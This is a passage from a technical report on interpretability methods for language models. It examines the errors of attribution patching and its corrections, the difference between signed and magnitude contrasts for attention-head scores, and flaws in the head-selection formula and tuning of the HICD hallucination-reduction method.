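Kramár and colleagues likewise tested how quickly attribution patching leads to the components with the largest effects, but did not report how close the estimated effect sizes were to the actual ones. They used Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching did better than the other fast methods they tried, and only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. Patching only the top-ranked components would miss an important one that ranked low, so they also patched random subsets of the remaining components and compared the results for subsets with and without each component.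 This gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any component they missed, assuming that effects roughly add up.

Zhang and Wang measured the errors in size by comparing estimates with activation patching in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing the right name, recalling a fact, and completing a date range with a later year. For the name task they swapped the names, and for the others they replaced one early token with a random one. M was the log-probability of the correct next token. Their main measure, top-5 relative error, is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

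For attribution patching, this error was 18% for GPT-2 on the name task and 53% for Llama-3.1-8B on factual recall. The median error across heads was much smaller, between 4% and 7% of the true effect in four models with random-token replacements. The estimates can therefore look accurate overall but have large errors for the heads that researchers most want to find. On the name task, the estimated top five heads in GPT-2 included 88% of the true top five. For Llama-3.1-8B on factual recall, the figure was 46%.

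Over 50 prompts of the name task, activation patching gave head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11) an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so someone who examined only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang also replaced a head's output either with zero, as the importance score implicitly does, or with the head's output on another prompt. The median error was larger for zero in four of five comparisons. The difference was greatest for GPT-2 on the name task, with 13.2% for zero and 4.9% for the other prompt. Pythia-410M on the same task was the exception, with 9.4% for zero and 13.3% for the other prompt. The importance score's error may therefore be larger than the usual tests of attribution patching suggest.

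### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

The obvious repair is to calculate the curvature term and add it to the estimate. Zhang and Wang do this with a second backward pass, which gives the product Hδ without ever calculating the whole matrix H. They also define a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |predicted change|

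An R near zero means the correction hardly matters, and an R near 1 means it is about as large as the estimate. For L4H11, R was 1.32. The correction raised the head's estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, still far from the true effect of 0.765, and its rank from 27th to 12th.

For large changes, a single correction may not be enough. In the saturated Name Mover example, it raises the estimated fall from 0.10 to 0.59, but the true fall is 3.92. R is about 5, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable, even though the corrected value is still wrong. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the replacement into several equal steps and calculate a new gradient and curvature at each. With five steps, the estimate in the example is 4.00. In theory, the upper limit on the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

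The table gives the top-5 relative errors, in percent, for five of the fourteen combinations of model and task. The last two columns are for integrated gradients and GIM, two other ways of modifying the gradient.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
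| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |

On Pythia-410M, a second-order correction more than doubled the error of the first-order estimate. The corrected estimate overshot because the curvature changed during the replacement. Using five steps removed the overshoot, but the result was only slightly better than the first-order estimate.

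The reliability score R flags most bad estimates, along with many good ones. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Calculating R requires the same second backward pass as the correction, so anyone who has R already has the corrected estimate. R is therefore mainly useful for deciding where to use more computation, either on several steps or on an exact patch.

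The correction is also difficult to apply to many heads at once. Zhang and Wang describe changing all the heads together in one calculation and then reading off each head's part. But each part then includes interactions with the changes to other heads, which the formula for replacing one head leaves out. Getting the curvature term for one head alone requires a separate calculation.

### What integrated gradients and GIM try to estimate

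Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points along the path from A to A′, instead of using only the gradient at A. If only one head changes, the average over the whole path, multiplied by δ, exactly equals the effect of replacing that head. In the saturated example, ten evenly spaced points give a fall of 3.92, which is correct to two decimal places.

Applying integrated gradients to each head separately takes more computation than patching the heads directly, which it is meant to replace. Zhang and Wang calculate that using ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would need 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days of GPU time per task. Direct patching needs 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Integrated gradients for single heads is therefore mainly useful for checking other estimates.

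Using more points along the path should bring the estimate closer to the true effect, but on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, ten points still left an error of about 41%. Very sharp bends along the path could explain some of this. The experiment may also have measured a different effect from the one the gradients estimate. Until the cause is known, the 53% figure for Llama-3.1-8B is weak evidence about how much error comes from curvature alone.

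One version of integrated gradients uses less computation by moving all the components together, so ten points take only ten passes per prompt. It estimates how much each component contributes to the effect of changing them all together, which can differ from the effect of replacing that component alone.

GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues, is also designed to account for joint changes. They compare the problem to two soldiers shooting at a prisoner. Stopping only one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither is responsible. A similar problem arises inside a softmax, so GIM flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, which brings in tokens with different values and keeps the gradient from vanishing. It also treats the size in the rescaling step as a constant and halves the gradient at multiplications, which fixes the double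 counting in the query and key example.

Edin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for GIM on a benchmark for finding circuits. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on the top five heads in 12 of 13 cases. On a smaller sample from Pythia-410M, however, GIM's median error across heads was lower, at 2.6% compared with 4.4% for attribution patching. The two papers' results are compatible because GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several things together, while Zhang and Wang scored it on the effect of replacing one head.

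### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) patches a small number of components and uses the observed errors to adjust the estimates for the rest. Because many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, the method takes the median error from a representative sample and adds it to every unchecked estimate. The remaining time is used to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same total time only on the largest estimates. The tests were on neurons, of which each layer has 14,336, so they don't establish a similar gain for heads.

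For attention heads, Zhang and colleagues looked at errors that recur across prompts. For each combination of model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and calculated each measured head's average error. They then used it to correct the head's average estimated effect on 100 new prompts. This reduced the error by 75–79% on factual recall in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. They had chosen which heads to measure on each prompt by the size of the estimates, and a head's errors on prompts where its estimate is large may not represent its errors on other prompts.

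Averaging over more prompts does not remove these errors, because most have the same sign. In the averaged estimates for heads, 81% to 96% of the total error remained after positive and negative errors cancelled. The correction also can't be added directly to an importance score, because it applies to averages that keep the sign of each effect, and the importance score discards each example's sign before averaging.

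The follow-up also gives practical reasons to prefer exact patching to second-order corrections. In the tests on neurons, five-step corrections for 256 selected neurons took longer than patching every neuron in the layer. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B, one second-derivative calculation took about as long as 15 exact patches. An exact patch took about 0.009 seconds, so patching all 1,152 heads would take about ten seconds per prompt. For short prompts like these, researchers can often measure every head. Gradient estimates are more useful when the prompts are very long or the dataset is large, but even then, exactly patching a few of the highest-ranked heads and a small random sample of the others would reveal some of the worst errors.

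## What does subtracting the score for another answer measure?

A head with a high importance score for the answer "Mary" may make "Mary" more likely relative to "John", or it may make every name more likely. To tell these cases apart, researchers compute a second score with "John" as the answer and subtract it from the first. If both scores keep their signs, the result is the signed contrast, which gives the head's first-order effect on the logit difference between the two answers. The magnitude contrast, which Jiang and colleagues use as one input when choosing heads, takes absolute values before subtracting. It can therefore be negative for a head that strongly raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", and positive for a head that does the opposite.

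### Why this answer rather than another?

Both contrasts go back to philosophy, where Peter Lipton and others argued that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Researchers first used this idea to explain image classifiers. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) traced a chosen class back through a network to the neurons that contributed to it, and included a contrastive version. According to *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017), the contrastive version cancels the neurons that several classes share and amplifies those that distinguish one class from the others.

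*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) illustrates the problem with an image of a zebra and an elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a standard method, highlighted both animals whether the class being explained was "zebra" or "African elephant". The contrastive versions highlighted only the animal that matched the class. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) put the general question as "Why P, rather than Q?"

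*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied the idea to language models, where a single prediction involves grammar, meaning and tone at once. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary gradient score usually assigns most of the importance to the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not which verb it is. The contrastive score highlighted "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when the foil was "walking".

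Yin and Neubig subtract the model's output for the foil from its output for the target, take the gradient of the result, and multiply that gradient by the vector for each input word. The signed contrast uses a head's output in place of the word's vector, and is otherwise the same calculation up to a minus sign.

They tested their scores on grammatical choices, such as "themselves" or "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". In each sentence, a rule picks out the word that should determine the correct choice, here "teenagers". Across 12 types of sentence, the contrastive scores generally agreed with the rules better than the ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. Because the rules come from English grammar, the test assumes that the models rely on the same words a grammarian would.

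### The loss already compares the target with its competitors

An ordinary importance score also involves a comparison, because the model's probabilities have to add up to 1. Let z(v) be the logit of token v and p(v) its probability. Let c(v) be the derivative of z(v) with respect to the head's gate ξ, taken at ξ = 1. If c is 2 for "Mary", strengthening the head by 1% raises the logit of "Mary" by about 0.02. For a one-token answer y, the loss is

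L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σᵥ exp z(v)

The derivative of the first term is −c(y). The derivative of the second is the average of c over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. The signed score is therefore

s(y) = −[c(y) − c̄], where c̄ = Σᵥ p(v) c(v)

Strengthening a head lowers the loss only if it raises the target's logit by more than this average. A head that adds the same amount to every logit has a score of zero because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

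The derivative of a single logit doesn't have this property. Wang and Wang (2022) illustrate this with a linear classifier in *Why Not Other Classes?*. Increasing a feature's weight by the same amount for every class leaves the predictions unchanged, but it changes how much the feature seems to contribute to each class. In the same way, c(y) alone could be large for a head that has no effect on the model's choice.

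Separating the target from the other tokens gives another form of the score:

s(y) = −[1 − p(y)] · [c(y) − r(y)]

Here r(y) is the head's average effect on the competing tokens, weighted by their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The second bracket is the target's advantage over its competitors. Wang and Wang call this kind of comparison a weighted contrast and prove that, for gradient methods, it is equivalent to explaining the target's probability instead of its logit.

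They tested the method on several image datasets, including one of 200 bird species. For each photo, they kept only the regions that counted as evidence for the model's second choice and blurred the rest. They then measured the probability of the second choice relative to the first, which averaged 0.29 before blurring. It rose to 0.41 when they chose the regions with an ordinary heatmap method, and to 0.78 when they used the weighted contrast. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated this experiment and got 0.46 with the ordinary method and 0.76 with the weighted contrast. Their heatmaps showed much larger areas of negative evidence than the published ones, but they reproduced the main result.

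"Equivalent" here means equal up to a positive factor, which makes no difference within one example but matters when averaging over many. The derivative of the probability is p(y)[1 − p(y)] times the target's advantage, while the derivative of the loss is −[1 − p(y)] times the advantage. A score based on the probability therefore gives little weight to examples on which the model is confident, whether it is right or wrong, while the importance score, which is based on the loss, does so only when the model is confident and right.

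This weighting can be severe. Suppose a head gives the target an advantage of 1 on each of 100 examples, and the model assigns the target a probability of 0.99 on 90 of them and 0.2 on the other ten. The absolute signed scores are 0.01 on the 90 easy examples and 0.8 on the ten hard ones, so the hard examples account for about 90% of the head's importance score. A ranking by importance may therefore mostly reflect hard examples, even if the dataset contains few of them.

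Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same saturation in patching experiments. With the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the log-probability of the right answer in GPT-2 medium levelled off after layer 17. Once the right answer is the model's top prediction, its log-probability can hardly rise, even if its lead over other answers is still growing.

Low weight on the easy examples doesn't mean that the head is dispensable there, because the flat-gradient problem also occurs in the final softmax. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.99, there is only one competitor, and a head gives the target a logit advantage of 6. The signed score is −0.06, so the estimated increase in loss from removing the head is 0.06. If the logits respond linearly, removing it actually lowers the target's probability to 0.20 and raises the loss by 1.61.

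### Subtracting with the signs kept

Now compute the signed score for a foil, y′, on the same prompt. The model's prediction doesn't depend on which answer the experimenter scores, so all the logits and probabilities are the same as before. The average c̄ is also the same, and it cancels:

s(y) − s(y′) = −[c(y) − c̄] + [c(y′) − c̄] = −[c(y) − c(y′)]

The probabilities have dropped out, so the score is no longer weighted by confidence. The remaining difference, D = c(y) − c(y′), is the head's first-order effect on the logit difference. D is positive when strengthening the head favours the target, and removing the head should lower the logit difference by about D. A head that raises both answers' logits equally has a D of zero, however large its importance score.

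The cancellation happens because the logit difference equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. So a head with a D of 1 multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7, to the extent that the first-order estimate is accurate.

The signed contrast also needs only one backward pass, from z(y) − z(y′), rather than a separate pass for each answer. With several foils, the pass starts from the target's logit minus the average of the foils' logits. Because this difference comes before the final softmax, the softmax no longer adds to the estimate's error. In the confident-model example above, D is 6 and removing the head lowers the logit difference by exactly 6. Curvature earlier in the network can still cause error.

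A comparison between two tokens leaves out all the others. In an example from Wang and Wang, the bird classifier's top three guesses for one photo were groove-billed ani, fish crow and shiny cowbird. When they compared each class only with its strongest rival, the results for the ani and the crow were opposites, and neither contained information about the cowbird. The weighted contrast showed that the bird's head was stronger evidence for the cowbird than for the ani. The signed contrast for an attention head has the same limitation as the two-class comparison. Swapping the target and the foil only reverses its sign, and a head that makes a third answer more likely than either may have a D of zero.

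As in patching, a positive effect on the logit difference may come from lowering the foil's logit instead of raising the target's. Reporting s(y) and s(y′) alongside the contrast would distinguish these cases.

The foil also has to be a real alternative, which is easy to find in a sentence with two names but harder to find elsewhere. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used the logit difference between a wrong token and a better one to study mistakes by Qwen3 models. In one case, the prompt forbade commas but the smallest model wrote one, so they compared the comma with " and". They required a logit difference of more than 1, partly because changes in numerical precision alone can shift logits by up to about 0.5. Inserting the alternative also had to make the model continue correctly. Only 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark, yielded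 a pair that met their criteria.

### Subtracting after taking absolute values

The magnitude contrast on one example is

M = |s(y)| − |s(y′)| = |c(y) − c̄| − |c(y′) − c̄|

This difference compares how far the head's effect on each answer is from the average effect, c̄, regardless of direction. The average no longer cancels in general, so the result depends on the answers' probabilities. A likely answer has a large weight in the average, which moves the average closer to the head's effect on that answer and tends to make that answer's score smaller.

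The following results about M are derived from the definitions and do not appear in the papers cited above. Applying Wang and Wang's weighted contrast to a head's gate is also original to this report.

Suppose that only the target and the foil have appreciable probability, so that p(y′) = 1 − p(y). Each answer is then the other's only competitor. The signed scores are

s(y) = −[1 − p(y)] D and s(y′) = p(y) D

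and the magnitude contrast is

M = [1 − p(y)] |D| − p(y) |D| = [1 − 2p(y)] |D|

Since |D| can't be negative, the sign of M depends only on whether the target's probability is above or below one half, and M doesn't indicate which answer a head favours. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.9, then M = −0.8|D|. Every head that affects the choice has a negative M, and the heads with the largest effects rank last. At a probability of 0.1, M = 0.8|D|, and the same heads rank first. At 0.5, every head has an M of zero.

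The same formula holds with more than two likely tokens, as long as the head changes only the target's logit. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 0.49. At that probability, a head that raises only that name's logit by 1 has an M of 0.02 and a D of 1. A head that lowers only that logit by 1 pushes the model towards the wrong answer, but it also has an M of 0.02. Its D is −1.

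### Four heads in two different orders

Suppose the target has a probability of 0.4, the foil 0.2 and one other token 0.4. The table compares four heads that affect the three logits differently. The importance scores on this example are the absolute values of the signed scores.

| Head | c for target, foil, other | Signed score for target | Signed score for foil | Effect on logit difference, D | Magnitude contrast, M |
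|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1, −1, 0 | −0.8 | +1.2 | 2 | −0.4 |
| S | 2, 2, 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0, 1, 0 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.6 |
| U | 1, 0, 0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | 1 | +0.2 |

Heads R and S have the same importance score for the target, 0.8, but only R affects the choice between the target and the foil. S lowers the loss by raising both answers above the third token. The signed contrast D is 2 for R and 0 for S, so it correctly separates the two heads.

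The magnitude contrast, M, ranks R and S in the opposite order. R has an average effect of 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2 on the logits. Its effect on the target is 0.8 above this average, and its effect on the foil is 1.2 below it. Both differences reflect a preference for the target, but M subtracts the second distance from the first, which gives 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. For S, the average effect is 1.2 and the effects on both answers are 0.8 above it, so M is zero.

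From highest to lowest, D ranks the heads R, U, S, T, and M ranks them U, S, R, T. The top two heads by M include S, which has no effect on the choice, and leave out R, which has the largest effect. Reversing the sign of every entry in R's second column would make R favour the foil just as strongly. Its D would become −2, but its M would still be −0.4.

The magnitude contrast M equals D when strengthening a head lowers the loss for both answers, because both signed scores are then negative. This can happen when a head promotes a whole category, such as names, and promotes the target a little more than the foil. For example, effects of 3, 2 and 0 give signed scores of −1.4 and −0.4, so M and D are both 1. If strengthening the head raises the loss for both answers, M equals −D. When the signed scores have opposite signs, as they do for R, T and U, M depends on c̄.

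The size of M is also never larger than the size of D, because the absolute values of two numbers can't differ by more than the numbers themselves do. An M far from zero is therefore good evidence that a head shifts the model between the two answers, but not of which answer it shifts the model toward. If M is near zero, the head may have no effect or a very large one.

Another option is to use the difference between the two probabilities, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports alongside the logit difference. Its derivative is

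p(y) [c(y) − c̄] − p(y′) [c(y′) − c̄]

This gives 0.56 for R, 0.32 for U, 0.16 for S and −0.24 for T. The order is the same as for D, but S is no longer zero, because raising two logits equally adds more to the probability of the more likely answer. The probability difference also depends on the model's starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

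The choice of measure can also change the results of direct interventions. When Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, the last token of the subject appeared more important when they measured probability than when they measured the logit difference. They also argue that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. This can happen, for example, when the answer's probability is already close to zero and can hardly fall further.

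### Averaging over a dataset

For a fixed set of prompts, subtracting the scores on each example and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then subtracting. However, the result does depend on where the absolute values are taken. Suppose a head favours whichever name comes first in the sentence, and the target comes first in half of the prompts. The head's effects are those of R in that half and have the opposite signs in the other half. With the probabilities in the table, four plausible calculations give four different results.

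| Calculation over the dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of D | 0 |
| Average of the absolute value of D | 2 |
| Average importance for the target minus average importance for the foil | −0.4 |
| Average signed scores first, then take absolute values and subtract | 0 |

The average of D is zero because the head doesn't help the model choose the right name overall. Its average absolute value is 2 because the head strongly affects the choice in every prompt. Both results are correct, and together they describe the head well. The magnitude contrast of −0.4 reflects neither fact. The last calculation agrees with the average of D here, but not in general. If every prompt in a dataset resembled the one in the table, that calculation would give R a value of −0.4.

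Researchers who want a score that ignores direction should therefore subtract first and take the absolute value afterwards. For example, one of Yin and Neubig's methods takes the gradient of the target's output minus the foil's, then adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Yin and Neubig left this method out of their study with human participants, partly because it gives no information about direction. In that study, contrastive explanations significantly improved participants' guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had predicted.

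An experiment with a different kind of contrast shows how informative the sign can be. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) hid a fact in a long text and measured how much each head added to the answer's logit. They subtracted the contribution from the rest of the text from the contribution from the hidden fact, after adjusting for length, and kept negative results. On Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 heads with the highest scores reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Ablating heads with the most negative scores left performance close to its original level. These heads also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but mainly from elsewhere in the text. Ranking the heads by absolute value could have mixed the two groups.

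### Answers with several tokens

The cancellation of c̄ depends on scoring both answers after the same text. For an answer of more than one token, the loss is averaged over the tokens, and the model predicts each token from the text before it, so scoring the foil puts part of the foil into the input. Jiang and colleagues, for example, compute head outputs on the question followed by the answer, so the input is different for each wrong answer.

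Suppose a question about a city has "New York" as the target and "Los Angeles" as the foil, each two tokens long. The model predicts "New" and "Los" after the same text, but it predicts "York" after "New" and "Angeles" after "Los". At the second step, the head outputs, the probabilities and the average c̄ can therefore differ between the two answers. The signed contrast is still the head's first-order effect on the difference between the two average losses, with the sign reversed when it is stated as a preference for the target. If the code sums the token losses instead of averaging them, the contrast describes the odds between the two complete answers. In both cases, the probabilities no longer cancel, and the contrast includes the head's effect on completing each name as well as on choosing between them.

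Suppose a head has no effect on the first token but helps the model complete both names. At the second step it gives "York" and "Angeles" the same advantage of 2 over their competitors. "York" has a probability of 0.99 after "New", and "Angeles" has a probability of 0.8 after "Los". Averaged over two tokens, the signed scores are

s(y) = −½ × 0.01 × 2 = −0.01

s(y′) = −½ × 0.2 × 2 = −0.20

The head makes the complete foil, "Los Angeles", relatively more likely, but it has no influence on which city the model starts to name. The signed contrast is still +0.19, which makes the head appear to favour "Los Angeles", because the second token reintroduces the confidence weighting.

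Averaging the loss over tokens causes a further problem when the answers differ in length. If the foil is "Chicago", a single token, the first step counts in full for the foil but only half for "New York". Suppose a head raises the logits of "New" and "Chicago" by 2 each, the average effect at that step is 1.2, and the head has no effect on "York". The signed scores are then −0.4 for "New York" and −0.8 for "Chicago", so the contrast is +0.4 even though the head raises both first-token logits equally. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removes this particular error.

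The signed contrast keeps its simple meaning if the two answers have the same length and differ only in the last token. If the foil were "New Orleans", also two tokens, the scores for "New" would cancel, and the model would predict "York" and "Orleans" after the same text. The result would be −D/2, where D is the head's effect on the logit difference at the second step. The division by two comes from averaging over the two tokens.

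Another way to keep the input the same is to score a single token. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) uses only the logit of the first token the model generates. This would distinguish "New York" from "Los Angeles", but not from "New Orleans", which begins with the same token. Tan and colleagues instead look for the earliest token at which a response goes wrong, and compare it with an alternative at the same position. This handles answers that begin with the same token, but not errors that build up over several steps. They leave contrasts between whole phrases to future work.

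Sometimes many single tokens are correct, as when a model must complete a date range with any later year. For such tasks, *Beyond Patching* adds up the probabilities of all the correct two-digit completions and subtracts the total for the incorrect ones. Taking the logarithm of each total before subtracting would give a closer counterpart of the signed contrast. The derivative would then be the head's average effect on the logits of the correct completions minus its average effect on those of the incorrect ones, with likelier completions weighted more heavily in each average. c̄ would cancel again, and the total probability of each group would not affect the result.

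## What have rankings based on right and wrong answers found?

HICD, which Jiang and colleagues designed to reduce made-up answers, scores attention heads on right and wrong answers, disrupts the heads it selects, and steers the model away from the disrupted version's predictions. It raised accuracy on most of the benchmarks they tried. But their formula contradicts their description of the selected heads, and we can't tell from the accuracy gains which is right. A more recent translation study includes the comparison between right and wrong words in the loss, then tests the highest-ranked heads directly.

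### How HICD chooses and uses heads

HICD starts from questions with one right answer and several wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues compute each head's importance score with the right answer as the target, and again with each wrong answer. Let I be the average score for right answers and I′ the average for wrong ones. They then calculate

F = I − I′

selection score = I − sF

F is the magnitude contrast averaged over the dataset. The factor s, which is unrelated to the signed score, sets how much F counts. The method selects the 30 or 70 heads with the highest selection scores, depending on the task.

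Next they flatten the attention of the selected heads, so that every token so far gets the same weight. At the tenth token, for example, each of the ten tokens gets a weight of 0.1. Each head still writes to the running state, but it writes a plain average of the value vectors instead of picking out particular tokens.

Finally, they run the original and disrupted models side by side and combine their predictions for each next token:

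log p(new) = (1 + α) log p(original) − α log p(disrupted) + constant

When α is positive, a token's score rises if the original model gives it a higher probability than the disrupted model does. This should reduce made-up content if the disrupted model produces more of it.

### What the formula selects

Substituting F into the selection score gives

selection score = (1 − s)I + sI′

At s = 0 the score is the ordinary importance score for right answers, I. At s = 1 it is I′ alone. At s = 10 it is −9I + 10I′, so importance to right answers lowers a head's score. The final settings for the eight tasks use s values of 1, 10, 20 and 50.

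Jiang and colleagues, however, describe the selected heads as ones that contribute to correct outputs, and say that they suppress heads behind incorrect ones. In an appendix, they also check the selection with a measure that rises when the selected heads overlap with the top heads for right answers, and falls when they overlap with the top heads for wrong answers. A plus sign in the formula, giving I + sF, would fit this description much better. Three invented heads illustrate the difference:

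| Head | I | I′ | Score at s = 1 | Score at s = 10 | Score at s = 10 with a plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| W | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| X | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.30 | −0.70 |

With the minus sign and s = 10, X ranks first, although it matters least for right answers. With a plus sign, W ranks first.

In the abstract of the published version, Jiang and colleagues call the heads "crucial to the model's prediction", which fits either sign. It is unclear whether their experiments used the minus sign, or whether they rescaled the two scores before combining them. Readers could check the released code for both.

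The minus sign may also matter less than you'd expect from the coefficients. If I and I′ are nearly equal for most heads, −9I and 10I′ mostly cancel, leaving roughly I, as they do for head V. The selected heads could then be the ones that matter for any answer. Jiang and colleagues don't report how closely the two scores agree.

Even the right sign would not reveal which answer a head favours, because the magnitude contrast ignores direction. Take the simple case from the previous section, with two likely one-token answers, where p is the probability of the right answer and D is the head's effect on the logit difference. The selection score is then

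[1 − p + s(2p − 1)] |D|

At p = 0.7 and s = 10, this is 4.3|D|, so the formula as published ranks the heads with the largest effect on the choice first, whichever answer they make more likely. At p = 0.3 it is −3.3|D|, and the same heads come last. A plus sign would reverse both orders. The calculation is only a guide, because most answers in these benchmarks are longer than one token, but it suggests that the selection depends heavily on how often the model is already right.

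### Better answers from sensitive settings

On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, HICD raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 0.776 to 0.842. The gains were smaller on reading comprehension (from 0.434 to 0.467 on RACE-High, a set of high-school questions) and on science questions with a supporting fact (from 0.514 to 0.558 on OpenBookQA). Three newer models also improved on HellaSwag, by 0.014 to 0.047. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, LLaMA-2-7B improved on two of the three measures but fell from 28.5 to 24.0 on the other.

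The HellaSwag gain depends on s in a surprising way:

| s | Accuracy on HellaSwag |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.833 |
| 20 | 0.842 |
| 30 | 0.749 |
| 50 | 0.742 |
| 70 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 0.737 |

Raising s from 20 to 30 loses about 935 correct answers out of 10,042 and leaves the model worse than it was without HICD, even though the formula hardly changes. Dividing the selection score by s doesn't affect the ranking and gives I/s + (I′ − I), so only the weight on I changes, from 0.05 to 0.033. This could still change some of the selected heads if I and I′ differ by only a few percent.

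Jiang and colleagues describe the effect of s as "relatively subtle", which is fair for other tasks, but on RACE-High accuracy barely changed. It stayed between 0.460 and 0.467 as s went from 1 to 100, although the formula went from I′ alone to −99I + 100I′. Either the formulas select much the same heads, or different heads work about equally well. In both cases, the accuracy is weak evidence for any particular account of what the formula selects.

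It is also unclear which settings produced some of the main results. For OpenBookQA, the list of final settings gives s = 1, but in the test that varied s, s = 1 gave an accuracy of 0.544, and the reported 0.558 came from s = 10. For RACE-High, the list gives s = 50, but the reported figure came from s = 100.

Jiang and colleagues used a single random seed for all the experiments and report the highest accuracy they observed across runs. They also tuned α, s and the number of heads separately for each task. The best figures in the tuning tables match the main results, so the researchers seem to have tuned and evaluated on the same questions. The reported gains are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, and the researchers did not measure how much the gains would vary with another seed.

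### Why a gain doesn't identify the heads

For one-token answers, let r be the logit difference between the right and wrong answers in the original model, and r′ the same difference in the disrupted model. Combining the two models gives

r(new) = r + α(r − r′)

Suppose r is −0.2, so the original model scores the wrong answer slightly higher, and flattening the heads lowers the difference to −0.6. With α = 1.1, the new difference is −0.2 + 1.1 × 0.4 = +0.24, and the right answer now scores higher. This only requires the disruption to hurt the right answer more than the wrong one, so the heads might retrieve facts, follow the grammar or keep track of the topic.

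Some of the gain doesn't require selecting heads. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the disrupted model with the original model, told to make things up, HellaSwag accuracy still rose to 0.803, a gain about 40% as large as HICD's. Context-aware decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the supporting text, beat HICD on RACE-High and OpenBookQA with LLaMA-2-7B.

They also compared flattening the selected heads with removing them. Flattening did better on most tasks, including HellaSwag (0.842 against 0.804). This is useful evidence about how to disrupt a head, but both versions use selected heads, and they report no test with random ones. They also report no test at s = 0, which would show whether the wrong answers add anything to the ordinary importance score.

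The settings for TruthfulQA are a stronger reason for doubt, because the best α there was −6. The combined prediction then becomes

r(new) = r + 6(r′ − r)

and the method moves the model towards the disrupted version instead of away from it. One of the three TruthfulQA measures rose from 41.2 to 53.7 with this setting. If disrupting the heads had mainly made the model less truthful, a negative α should have made the results worse. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a negative α favours the disrupted model's outputs, which they still call hallucinated. But because α can take either sign, tuning can produce a gain from heads that support right answers and also from heads that support wrong ones.

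### Heads chosen on other tasks

If HICD finds task-specific heads, heads chosen on another task should work less well. Jiang and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-7B on all eight tasks. In FACTOR, the model chooses the factual completion of a text, and in HaluEval-Sum, it judges whether a summary contains made-up content.

| Task | Original model | Heads chosen on this task | Heads chosen on other tasks |
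|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.776 | 0.842 | 0.804–0.834 |
| RACE-Middle | 0.564 | 0.598 | 0.563–0.596 |
| RACE-High | 0.434 | 0.469 | 0.445–0.458 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.522–0.544 |
| TruthfulQA | 28.05 | 35.14 | 31.20–34.90 |
| FACTOR (news) | 0.584 | 0.619 | 0.571–0.589 |
| FACTOR (Wiki) | 0.585 | 0.605 | 0.572–0.590 |
| HaluEval-Sum | 22.51 | 35.22 | 20.61–27.31 |

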